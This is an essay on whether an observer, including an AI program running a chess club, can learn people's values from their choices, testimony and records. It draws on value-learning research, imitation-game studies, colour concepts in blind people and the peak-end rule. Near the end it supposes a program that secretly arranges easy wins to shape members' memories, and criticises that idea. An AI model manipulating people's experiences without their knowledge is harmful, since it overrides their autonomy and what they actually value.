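Suppose the woman with the endgame books has had twenty chances to give up a rook for an attack. She took the eight that led to elegant combinations and declined the other twelve. If the observer's list includes giving up a rook but not elegance, she appears to make this sacrifice 40% of the time. Under the formula for noisy choice, she seems to dislike it slightly and to make a lot of mistakes. But she made no mistakes, because she loves one kind of rook sacrifice and has no interest in the other. A program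 that used this estimate to choose chess puzzles for her would tend to leave out the ones she would enjoy most.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) analyse a simple version of this problem in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They imagine Alice walking through a city to get coffee. She strongly prefers a small bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through a building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the shortcut will conclude that she prefers fast food.

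The remedy that Rane and colleagues propose is to infer two things together: Alice's rewards and her construal, which is the simplified picture of the city that she plans with. They also give a limit on how much worse a learner could do by ignoring her construal:

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1$$

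Here $T$ gives the real chances that each action leads to each result, and $\tilde T$ gives the chances in Alice's simplified picture. The last term measures the largest difference between the two, and $|R|^{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. The fraction multiplies the largest reward by 2 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5 and by 90 when it is 0.9, so a small misunderstanding about the city can cause a large loss for someone who plans far ahead. The formula gives the worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

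Rane and colleagues then simulated people walking through three mazes, where some of the blocks contained passages that a walker might not notice. In the hardest case, the walker ignored the passages and so reached her favourite goal in only one of the three mazes. A standard program inferred with high confidence that she preferred the other goal. A program that also modelled her construal of the maze inferred her preference correctly. When the researchers showed the same routes to 100 people, 70% judged her preference correctly in the hardest case, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. People evidently allow for what others have failed to notice, though not always.

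The experiment clearly demonstrates the problem, but the researchers had told the program which feature a walker might miss, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless such features. Alice's case is also easier than the chess club because the observer knows something that she doesn't. At the club, the players have a concept that the observer lacks, and an observer with no idea of elegance cannot consider whether the players see a move as elegant.

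How a person divides up a situation may also be part of what she values. People who value something treat facts about it as reasons, and to do that they first have to notice those facts. A tactful host sees that a guest is being left out before deciding to do anything about it. A strong chess player sees a bad bishop, one blocked by its own pawns, where a beginner sees only a bishop. It would be odd to say that the strong player first sees the board neutrally and then adds a wish to play well.

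This makes it risky to treat construals and rewards as separate ingredients, for much the same reason McDowell objected to splitting a value judgement into a description and an attitude. Rane and colleagues' method can partly account for this by starting from the assumption that certain construals and rewards tend to go together, but somebody still has to specify which ones do.

### Predicting how Danes react

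Munk, Olesen and Jacomy (2022), in *The Thick Machine*, compared a machine with human interpreters in a test inspired by Geertz. The task was to read a comment on a public Danish Facebook page and predict which of five emojis ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") the commenter had used to react to the same post. The researchers kept 175,000 comments, with equal numbers for each emoji, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

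The researchers trained a neural network on 80% of the comments, and it correctly predicted 51% of the reactions in the rest. Members of their own laboratory, all trained ethnographers and experienced Facebook users, played against it on a home-made arcade machine. The machine showed them only the text of each comment, which was the only information the network had. They were right 52% of the time.

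The players and the machine also made some of the same mistakes. Both mistook "sad" for "angry" in 22% of cases, and neither often confused "love" with "angry". But the players recognised 82% of the "love" reactions and only 25% of the "wow" ones, while the machine's accuracy varied less between reactions. The players made only 188 predictions, so their true accuracy could easily be anywhere between about 45% and 59%.

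The machine did surprisingly well, given that it ignored the order of the words. But the result is weak evidence about whether outsiders can judge as insiders do, because the ethnographers knew Facebook well and were hardly outsiders. They still failed on nearly half the comments, perhaps because a comment without its thread or its author does not contain enough information.

A machine could also predict every emoji click without understanding what the clicks meant. Someone may click "haha" out of amusement, sarcasm or despair, so a click can be as ambiguous as the eyelid movements in Geertz's example. Munk and colleagues recognise this, and suggest using the machine's failures to find the ambiguous comments that most deserve a human interpretation.

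### A test that could settle it

A better test would use new cases where insiders agree and surface features mislead. For chess, researchers could ask several strong players to independently judge a few hundred unpublished combinations, and keep those on which nearly all agreed. This takes the players' agreement as the standard, although they could all be wrong, as some of Steinitz's contemporaries were about his style.

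Suppose that players usually find a combination elegant if it gives up a lot of material, and that this rule alone predicts 75% of their verdicts. An outsider who had learned only this rule would score 75%, which might look like a fair grasp of elegance. The other 25% are a better test, because they are the cases the rule gets wrong: showy sacrifices that players find crude and quiet moves that they admire. An outsider who predicted these verdicts about as well as one player can predict the others' would have learned to apply the concept, even if nobody could say what the elegant combinations had in common. That would be strong evidence against shapelessness, at least for elegance in chess.

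Failure would be harder to interpret, since the outsider might only need more examples. The failure would support McDowell more strongly if another learner, who had tried to understand what players admire, succeeded after seeing the same examples. Learning to judge elegance in chess wouldn't guarantee that the outsider could learn to judge cruelty, which people can commit in a much wider range of situations than chess offers.

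Human outsiders would be awkward subjects for this test, because someone who learns to tell an elegant sacrifice from a showy one may come to love chess in the process, like MacIntyre's seven-year-old. Testing a language model instead would raise a different problem, because language models learn from human writing, including books in which chess players explain what they admire and why. A high score would therefore be due in good part to testimony.

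## How much an outsider can learn from what participants say

Suppose the observer can now read everything the members of the chess club have written, including notes on their games, the newsletter, the minutes and eleven years of messages. These answer some questions that another eleven years of attendance records might not have. The observer learns from messages that the woman with the endgame books leaves at ten to catch the last bus and avoids five-minute games because of her arthritis. In another message, she tells a friend what she promised her father.

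The observer could learn all these facts and still not know why players admire a quiet king move. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, think that someone who never plays can learn even this by talking to players.

### Fluent but unable to play

From the mid-1990s Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space from distant events such as black hole collisions. He never did the physics himself, but he found he could join in technical discussions. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this interactional expertise, which means being fluent in the language of a practice without being able to practise it.

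They give an example from 2000, when Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, which was building detectors four kilometres long. Collins doubted that the team knew enough about noise, the stray disturbances that can hide a signal. Barish answered that a 40-metre prototype had already got the noise low enough and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, an arrangement the big detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement might bring noise of its own, though he thought this would be the boring kind that takes hard work to remove.

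In his notes on the argument, Collins stops just before his own question and invites readers to guess it. Many will have followed every step and still have no idea what to say next. A clear explanation can make people feel that they understand more than they do, so an observer who has only read the members' messages may overestimate their own understanding.

Collins and Evans grant that the language of chess could not exist without people who play, but they think an individual can learn it just by talking with players. Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Collins explains this by pointing out that the lion's friends would have lion-like bodies and interests. He thought a lion cub that could learn to talk and grew up among people would learn to recognise chairs, even though its legs are the wrong shape for sitting on them. He did not think a computer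 could do the same, because nobody can bring one up in a society.

His real-life case is Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth but who spoke completely fluently. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger objected that even Madeleine had a body with a front and a back, so she had more than talk to learn from.

The strong interactional hypothesis, as Collins and Evans call it, is that someone who has only talked to practitioners can in principle become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses language alone. They add that such a person's technical judgements can be as good as a practitioner's. That contradicts Sinnicks's view that only people with experience of a practice can fully know its goods, unless knowing them fully includes knowing how they feel.

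The hypothesis is hard to test, because someone who fails may not have had enough conversation, and someone who passes may have drawn on experience as well as talk. Collins and Evans now think the hypothesis needs some modification, because certain conditions people are born with affect how the brain develops.

### Passing as an insider

Researchers look for interactional expertise with the imitation game, an adaptation of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge from a group sends written questions to two hidden people, one a member of the group and the other pretending to be, and tries to tell which is which.

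Collins took a version of the test himself. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that an expert set seven questions about gravitational waves, and nine researchers in the field compared Collins's answers with those of a real physicist. Seven of the nine could not tell which was the physicist, and two chose Collins.

The test conditions helped Collins. Collins and Evans say that the test excluded mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and that someone edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Two judges guessing at random would both pick Collins one time in four, so the seven who could not decide are better evidence than the two who picked him. In another paper, Collins quotes a report that the physicist Alan Sokal was struck by Collins's skills in physics, but thought that such understanding would not be enough for more ambitious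 sociological research.

According to Cardiff University's *Publications*, a list of the research group's papers, colour-blind people could pass as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note just from hearing it, could not pass as people who have it. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colours all their lives, while most of us have hardly ever talked to anyone with perfect pitch. The colour-blind people's success is more convincing because the other group's failure shows that judges can catch pretenders. However, most colour-blind people see some colours, so they were not relying on talk alone.

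Collins and Evans expected their hypothesis to reach its limit with people who have been blind since early childhood, and were surprised when it did not. In *The Modified Imitation Game* (2021), Arsal, Suss and colleagues reported that blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. The likely reason is that blind people live among sighted people, while few sighted people spend much time with anyone who is blind. Arsal and colleagues note that judges wrote their own questions, so some pretenders may have faced harder ones, and that the analysis did not account for some participants playing several roles.

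In their own version, eight blind and eight sighted people described what goes through their minds when they cross a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Other people then read the descriptions one at a time and judged whether each was genuine. The scoring separates a judge's skill from a judge's credulity:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of genuine descriptions the judge accepts, $F$ is the share of fakes the judge accepts, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A judge who accepts 80% of the genuine descriptions scores zero if they also accept 80% of the fakes, and about 1.4 if they accept 30% of the fakes. Arsal and colleagues concluded that people can pick up a group's unspoken knowledge by immersing themselves in the group.

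### Knowing about colour without seeing it

Passing as sighted does not show how much a blind person knows about colour. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) investigated that knowledge by comparing people blind from birth with sighted people. The study had 20 blind participants and 19 sighted ones, according to *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021). When asked for a common colour for a banana, only half of the blind participants said yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones.

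But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to share a colour, and both thought this less likely for two books. They followed the same pattern with objects none of them had seen. The researchers described an imaginary island with green gems that supplied power and yellow devices that sprayed chemicals around the home, and asked how likely the next one was to be the same colour.

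Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people conveys a deeper understanding of colour better than it conveys isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow. Many people would have expected the opposite. On a view that goes back to the philosopher John Locke, a blind person can learn such facts but will miss any deeper understanding. If Bedny's point also holds for chess, the observer might learn from the members' notes why players admire economy, but still be unsure whether they would call a particular move elegant.

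Bedny's group later examined how blind people work out what things look like. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 adults who had been blind from birth and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of the same shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours was useful for only one of each pair. The blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, where 1 would mean that both put the objects in the same order. The figure for other sighted people was 0.72. Sighted participants sometimes mentioned books they owned when explaining their answers, whereas a blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

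People may know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables very accurately, but did not use colour when sorting the items into groups. Similarly, an outsider could learn from the club's newsletter that players dislike bad bishops and still fail to notice one on the board.

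### What language models get from text

A language model trained only on text provides a purer test of what testimony contains than blind adults do, because blind adults can also touch and hear things and ask questions.

Hauptman and colleagues asked a text-only version of GPT-4 their questions about colours. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. On the difference between the two objects in a pair, it agreed fairly well with the blind participants (0.6) but not reliably with the sighted ones (0.23). One plausible reason is that the model and the blind participants both had to rely on language, while sighted people could remember things they had seen. Hauptman and colleagues still think people and the model learned in different ways.

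When the researchers asked GPT-4 why it had chosen a certain number of colours for an instruction manual, its answer began "Most I've seen", though it had never seen a manual. People use such phrases to report their experience, and a model that learns from their writing can reproduce the phrases without having had the experience.

Other researchers have compared models with people across a much wider vocabulary. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) contains ratings from 3,500 people for nearly 40,000 concepts. The ratings measure how strongly each concept involves touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision, sensations inside the body, and action with various parts of the body. Researchers can ask a language model for the same ratings.

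*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023; a later version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) found that models did well on emotion and on how easily people can picture something, but much worse on the senses and movement. Training on images as well as text brought models closer to people on visual features. The study suggests that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts, though more sensory input may not improve them proportionally.

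Part of the gap may come from what people don't bother to write down. Chess players, for example, rarely describe the feel of the pieces, because their readers already know it. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which models gave better ratings after further training on some of the human ratings. Those ratings are also testimony, so people can report at least some of the missing information.

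Wallis (2024), in *LLMs and the Human Condition*, argues that people write mostly about practices. He says a language model learns more about what people do with cats, such as patting them and paying attention when they catch mice, than about what a cat is. He offers no experiment to support this. If he is right, an outsider should learn more from text about how a chess evening goes than about how it feels.

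Language models differ from people even on abstract ideas such as elegance, which might seem learnable from text alone. In psychology experiments, people asked to list the properties of abstract concepts often mention sensations, feelings and social situations. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two of these experiments with 21 language models and found a large and consistent difference between the models' answers and people's. The researchers also examined the internal workings of Gemma, a family of models, and found signs of structure related to sensations, inner states and social life. Models may therefore have learned more about these things than their answers show.

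An outsider who describes feelings the way insiders do may not be drawing on experience. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that people with this condition associate colours with almost the same emotions as everyone else. The researchers think these associations probably come from language and general knowledge. A model that writes convincingly about the thrill of a sacrifice may therefore be repeating what chess players conventionally say, and a member of the chess club may be doing the same.

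Lacking an experience can still affect how people answer. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from an early age agreed with sighted people that red is heavier than yellow, but the effect was weaker.

### Where participants' accounts fall short

Someone who only reads what insiders write may not know which of them to trust. Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, read some scientific papers about the toxicity of AZT and then stopped the public health service from using the drug to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Most scientists accepted that it worked, but Mbeki treated the claims of a few mavericks as a serious contribution to the debate. Martin Weinel, in a paper on the Cardiff University list, says that Mbeki had only "primary source knowledge" and that this is not enough for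 a technical decision. The observer at the chess club could make a similar but smaller mistake by trusting a newsletter that praises an opening the members have since abandoned.

Insiders also leave things out, even when they want to help. Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat some Russian measurements of sapphire, and Collins studied what scientists in such cases learn by visiting one another's laboratories. The hosts sometimes keep tricks to themselves. But they may also fail to realise that a visitor needs to hear something, while the visitor doesn't know to ask. They can only show some things, and they do others without realising that they matter.

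The club's records would help with some of these omissions. If a player writes "this is what I mean by elegant" beside a move, the observer can look at the position. A habit that none of the players has noticed may still show in their moves.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked the shoppers why they chose as they did, none mentioned position.

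Asking a person's friends can correct some mistakes. The psychologist Simine Vazire argued in 2010 that people judge their own inner states, such as anxiety, better than their friends do, but that friends are better judges of qualities people like to flatter themselves about, such as intelligence. Values are partly hidden, and people like to think well of their own. The woman with the endgame books probably knows better than anyone whether hard games absorb her, but her regular opponent may be a better judge of whether she plays them to be admired.

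### Asking people what they attend to

The questions also affect how much an observer learns from testimony. To find out whether someone values integrity, Edelman and colleagues suggest asking what she does when the truth would be unkind, or when she is under pressure to break a promise.

They also object to the common method of writing values as ordinary text and leaving a language model to interpret them. The text may be a political slogan, or so vague that it fails in new situations. For example, an automated moderator might ban members of a minority for using a slur they are trying to reclaim.

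One alternative is to treat a value as the things a person pays attention to when she chooses. If the woman with the endgame books said she valued "good chess", the interviewer would ask what she looks for in a game. She might mention positions where she has no idea what to do, and opponents who will stay to go through the game afterwards. The observer could check both answers against the record.

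Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried this approach in 2024 with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed them about how an AI system should respond to three divisive questions, including one from someone who wanted advice about abortion. It then summarised what each person thought it important to attend to. Participants next considered people who had moved from one of these values to another, and judged whether they had become wiser. When participants broadly agreed, the researchers linked the two values. These links form what they call a moral graph.

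About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked the wisest. These figures are weak evidence of accuracy, because a fluent chatbot can write a summary that pleases people without describing what they actually attend to. A more relevant result for an outside observer is that values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although the researchers had not decided in advance who counted as an expert. This suggests that outsiders can sometimes recognise an insider's better understanding once someone has put it into words.

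### An imitation game for chess players

Strong chess players could use an imitation game to test how much of chess an outsider can learn from what players say. Two outsiders who had never played would try to pass as players. One would have read everything that players write, and the other would have spent years talking to them. The strong players would ask about positions from unpublished games, so that neither could look up the answers, and each reply would have to name the move the writer most admired and explain why.

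If the judges could identify the reader but could not tell the talker from a real player, the result would support Collins and Evans, and an observer would need to join the members' conversations. If the judges could not identify the reader either, reading what members write would be enough, and a language model might do as well. MacIntyre's followers could claim support if the judges could still identify the talker after ten years of conversation, but no longer could once the talker had also played for a year.

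People who prefer to infer values from choices could run a different test. Before the club changed its time limits, they could predict how each member would respond, first from the records alone and then with the messages added. If the messages did not improve the predictions, the members' stated reasons would have added little to what their choices already showed. A large improvement would mean that the records had been missing something that affects what people do.

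Neither test would show whether an outsider knew what it is like to have forty seconds left on the clock. Mary could probably have passed as someone who sees colours before she left her black-and-white room, because she knew what people say about red and what makes them say it.

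## Whether an observer who misses the felt side will act wrongly

An observer that could pass as a chess player in conversation might still have no idea how it feels to run out of time. Whether that ignorance would lead it to harm the players depends on what it has to decide. Suppose the observer is now a program that runs the club, and it is deciding whether to open on a second evening, whether to replace the games with something that gives members the same ratings and prizes, and whether to sell the hall to pay for a swimming pool.

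### A second evening

On busy Thursdays members queue for a board, and few give up and go home. The program can infer that they want more chess than the club offers, so it opens the hall on Tuesdays too. It can do this without data on why they want more. If the inference is wrong, the members stay at home and the club wastes some rent.

A second evening could still do some harm. If the members split between the two evenings, the woman with the endgame books may lose her regular opponent. If the games are hard to stop playing, in the way some social media is hard to stop using, playing more may leave her worse off. But falling attendance would reveal the first problem within weeks, and members could avoid the second by not coming on Tuesdays. Knowing what a game feels like would help very little with this decision, as long as the program only offers the extra evening and doesn't sign anyone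 up for it.

### Ratings and prizes without the games

Suppose a company sells a twenty-minute test that estimates a player's rating as accurately as a season of games. The club could award its prizes on the test scores, and members would have their Thursdays free. A program that scored outcomes only by ratings, prizes and free time would count this as a clear improvement.

The club's records should be enough to prevent this mistake. The woman with the endgame books loses two games in three and turns down prize money so she can play strong opponents, so she can't be coming for ratings or prizes. A program could work this out from her choices without knowing anything about her feelings.

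A subtler replacement is harder to judge. The program could offer each member a computer opponent that plays exactly like one of her clubmates, blunders included. Nobody would have to wait for a board or cross town, and the moves and results would look the same as before. A member might find these games just as absorbing, or she might lose interest because her opponent doesn't mind losing. Nobody can tell from the records which would happen, since all her opponents so far have been people.

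Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, lost 4–1 in 2016 to AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. He told the New York Times in 2024 that he had retired because he "could no longer enjoy the game". The rules of Go had not changed, and he could have gone on playing other people. Someone with a record of every game he played before 2016 would have seen only that he had devoted decades to Go.

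### Selling the hall

To decide whether to sell the hall, the program has to compare the members' interests with other people's. Suppose it estimates that the club is worth 5 units a year to each of 30 members, and that a pool would be worth 1 unit to each of 200 swimmers. The pool is then worth more, 200 units to 150. But if the members feel everything twice as strongly as the program assumed, the club is worth 300 units and should stay open.

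The program can't tell from the members' choices who feels more strongly, because doubling all of a person's rewards leaves her choices the same. It could instead compare what people would pay, but £50 means less to a rich member than to a poor one.

Someone who had played chess and also swum could make a rough comparison, though a devoted player might overrate chess. They would also need a view about fairness, which neither experience would give them. Missing the felt side is therefore only one of the program's difficulties, but a serious one, because the sale is hard to reverse. After the sale the members would scatter, so nobody could use attendance records to discover that the program had made a mistake.

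### Would any feeling that matters show in some choice?

A defender of inference from choice can argue that leaving out feelings never matters. If two evenings feel different to a member and she cares about the difference, there must be some offer she would accept for one evening and refuse for the other. On this view, a program that seems to be missing a feeling only lacks data on some of her choices.

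This is persuasive for one person at a time, but it doesn't help us compare members with swimmers, who might differ in how intensely they feel without differing in any choice. It also assumes that a person's choices are consistent about which experience is better. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports a case in which they probably aren't.

Thirty-two male students at the University of California each put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the researchers secretly warmed the water by about one degree. The researchers varied the order of the trials and which hand the students used for each. The students turned a dial throughout to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the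 average was about 8.4 in both trials. It fell by 2.65 points over the extra 30 seconds, but most students were still in distinct discomfort.

The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one. Of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose it. The other 11, who had felt little or no relief, split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

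Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to how people remember pain, which is mostly by its worst moment and its end, with little regard for how long it lasted. On average the students judged correctly which trial was longer, but they hardly used this knowledge when they chose. One of them muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The experiment was small, but later research supports the explanation. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined the results of many studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* and found that the peak and the end had a large and robust effect, stronger than that of duration.

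Kahneman and colleagues don't believe these students would have kept their hands in the slowly warming water if someone had offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds. If that is right, the felt difference does show in a possible choice, as the defender claimed. But that choice is the opposite of the one the students made from memory, and an observer can't tell from the two choices alone which to trust. Kahneman and colleagues called the preference for the longer trial a mistake partly because the students had used a dial to report what they felt during the trials. A program given only people's choices of which trial to repeat would have caused them more pain.

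### Whether memory or experience should rule

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. Errors of memory can lead people to choose an option that feels worse and is no better in any other way.

*Distinguishing between experienced utility and remembered utility* argues that health policy should sometimes take account of how people look back on an illness or forward to it, as well as how it feels from moment to moment. Kahneman himself moved in this direction, saying in a 2018 interview that people don't want to be happy in the sense he had been measuring, and that being satisfied with the story of their lives is much more important to them. Research on unemployment gives this some support. In 2010 Andreas Knabe and colleagues found that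 unemployed people felt worse than people with jobs during each activity, but felt as good over an average day because they spent less time working, which was unpleasant. Yet unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives and try hard to find work.

Doctors face the same dispute. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes a trial in which doctors ended some patients' colonoscopies by briefly leaving the instrument still, which added discomfort but made the last moments less painful. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant, and more of them came back for another. The extra discomfort may have helped to catch some cancers early. Kahneman and colleagues had expected few patients to agree in advance to more pain for the sake of a better memory, but most of those who had been through both versions to choose the longer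 one again. They left open which preference a doctor should follow.

In the cold-water experiment, experience seems a better guide than memory, because the extra half-minute achieved nothing. The chess case is less clear. The woman with the endgame books may be absorbed for two hours and then lose a rook in the last five minutes, and the loss may make her remember the whole evening less fondly. A program designed to give her fond memories of her Thursdays could end each one with an easy win. She would probably come more often, but she has spent eleven years choosing hard games. The program could not infer from her memory of the evening, or from the sum of its moments, that she wants to play well.

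### Keeping the feeling and losing the game

A program might try to correct its ignorance by measuring feelings directly. The philosopher Robert Nozick described where this could lead in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined people floating in a tank while a machine stimulates their brains so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose their experiences in advance, and once inside they don't know they are there. Nozick thought we would have good reason not to plug in, because we want to do certain things and not only to have the experience of doing them.

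Some of this reluctance may be attachment to the life people already have. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives outside, about half chose to stay. Still, plenty of people seem to care about more than their experiences, and Scheffler's asteroid example is a separate reason to think so.

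If the program learned from brain scans that absorption makes Thursdays special for this member, it could give her a headset that produces the same absorption at home, with no board and no opponent. The program would have more information about her feelings than any clubmate has, but it would have taken away her chess. If Grietzer is right that people promote chess by playing it, no substitute that removes the playing could serve what she values.

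Schmer-Galunder (2025), in *Anthropology for AI*, warns more broadly about automating activities whose worth lies in doing them. Systems built to optimise, she writes, "risk destroying the practices that create meaning in the first place". Exchanging gifts achieves nothing economically but binds people together, and a slow search for consensus lets everyone feel heard. A program designed for efficiency could remove both. She compares this to German foresters replacing mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree. The method spread around the world, but the simplified forests lost their undergrowth, insects and birds, and became more vulnerable to storms and disease.

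The comparison is suggestive, though she gives no example of an AI system that has done this kind of damage. Much of what she fears losing is also social, not specifically a matter of feeling. An observer who tracked which neighbours helped each other might notice them drifting apart after they stopped exchanging gifts. Some harms that look like a failure to understand feelings may come from recording too narrow a range of behaviour.

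### Predicting people after the practice has changed

Even a wider record would cover only the club's past. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how well an observer can use an agent's past behaviour to predict what it will do in new conditions. Their agents are AI systems that have learned the true effects of their actions in familiar conditions and choose whatever they expect to turn out best. An observer can see what these agents do and how well it turns out, but not the model of the world that guides them.

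Their simplest result also applies to a chess club. Suppose the committee plans to ban talking in the hall, which happened to be quiet on 90% of past Thursdays. Chance events, such as a cancelled bus, decided which nights one member came, and the observer somehow knows which of her evenings went well by her own standards. On 80% of the nights she came, the hall was quiet and her evening went well. On 70% of the nights she stayed at home, the hall was quiet and her evening went badly.

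With the ban in force, coming to the club would go well at least 80% of the time, however the previously noisy nights turned out. Staying at home would go well at most 30% of the time. The advantage of coming, $\Delta$, is therefore at least 0.5:

$$\Delta \;\ge\; P_{\text{come}}(\text{quiet, good})+P_{\text{home}}(\text{quiet, bad})-1 = 0.8+0.7-1 = 0.5$$

Because this is above zero, the observer can be sure that an agent of this kind would still come. If the hall had been quiet on only 10% of nights, neither probability could exceed 0.1, so the guaranteed advantage would be at most −0.8, and she might come or stay away. If the hall had never been quiet, the guaranteed advantage would be −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer would learn nothing from the records.

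Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Two models of the disease fit everything the system has done, but they give different success rates if another drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. The first treatment then succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80% under one model, compared with 80% and 40% under the other. The system would choose differently depending on which model it had learned, and its past behaviour doesn't show which one that is.

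Watching an agent in more environments narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that when an agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, an observer can't use its past behaviour to rule out any of its options. The guarantees also disappear if the agent is pursuing something whose connection to the observer's measure of success is unknown. A program that judged the member's evenings by her rating could have this problem.

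People are not as consistent as the agents in these proofs, and an observer of people can also use what it knows about similar people. The results therefore apply only loosely to the club. They still explain why the offer of computer opponents was so much harder to judge than the second evening. The members have never faced anything like it, and their response will depend on how the change affects their experience of a game.

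### When players got help from machines

Correspondence chess has already gone through a change of this kind. Players have days to choose each move, and they used to rely mainly on printed books. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a leading player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship by three points. As late as 1996, commercial chess engines were too weak to affect play much. Engines are now far stronger, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players consult them. According to a press article reposted on Slashdot, 119 of the 136 games in the 32nd world championship were draws.

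Edwards, who won that championship, writes in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that the draws also reflect a "mammoth investment in human time" by players who have learned how to work with engines. In one of his games, the computer rated giving up a piece as worthwhile only after he had forced it to examine the consequences. An observer might miss this work and conclude from the draws that the engines play the games and the people only pass on the moves.

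Other players think the help has ruined the game. In *use of engines in correspondence games*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one player calls engine assistance madness and asks why anyone would bother playing. Lichess bans engines from its correspondence games. ICCF's *… but they need to use their own brains!!*, published in the federation's magazine, defends the assisted game. It maintains that engines have not killed correspondence chess, although a grandmaster working with computers had lost a match against six of them.

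These players had once played the same game by post, using much the same books. Their records from before the engines would probably not have shown who would enjoy guiding an engine and who would quit.

### Asking, leaving it to the players, and caution

The simplest remedy is to ask people before changing what they do. If the program described the computer opponents to the members, many could say they would hate them. But some might not know until they had tried, for the reasons Paul gives about unfamiliar experiences. A trial month would help, though members might leave during it, or get used to the new games and forget what they had liked about the old ones. People can also misjudge an experience afterwards. The students in the cold-water experiment said the longer trial had caused them less discomfort overall, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

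Asking people about an intervention can also stop it from working. Armitage points out that if patients know why a doctor is prolonging a procedure, they may no longer remember it as less unpleasant. He still thinks doctors who don't tell them fail to respect their autonomy, since most patients would consider the extra pain important. The same reasoning applies to a program that secretly arranges easy wins.

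The program could instead leave decisions about chess to the players. This worked fairly well for correspondence chess, because the ICCF and Lichess chose different rules and players can pick between them. But participants don't always choose freely. One player in the Lichess discussion believes the federation allowed engines only because it couldn't stop people using them. Members may also protect habits that drive newcomers away. And if only members vote on selling the hall, the swimmers have no say.

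The program could be cautious where its inferences are weakest, making an untried change only if members can ignore or reverse it. That rule would allow the Tuesday evenings, and also computer opponents as long as people who wanted a human opponent could still find one. But members would miss out on any improvement that can't be tried on a small scale first. The cautious choice for the hall is unclear, because the town goes without a pool for as long as the club stays open.
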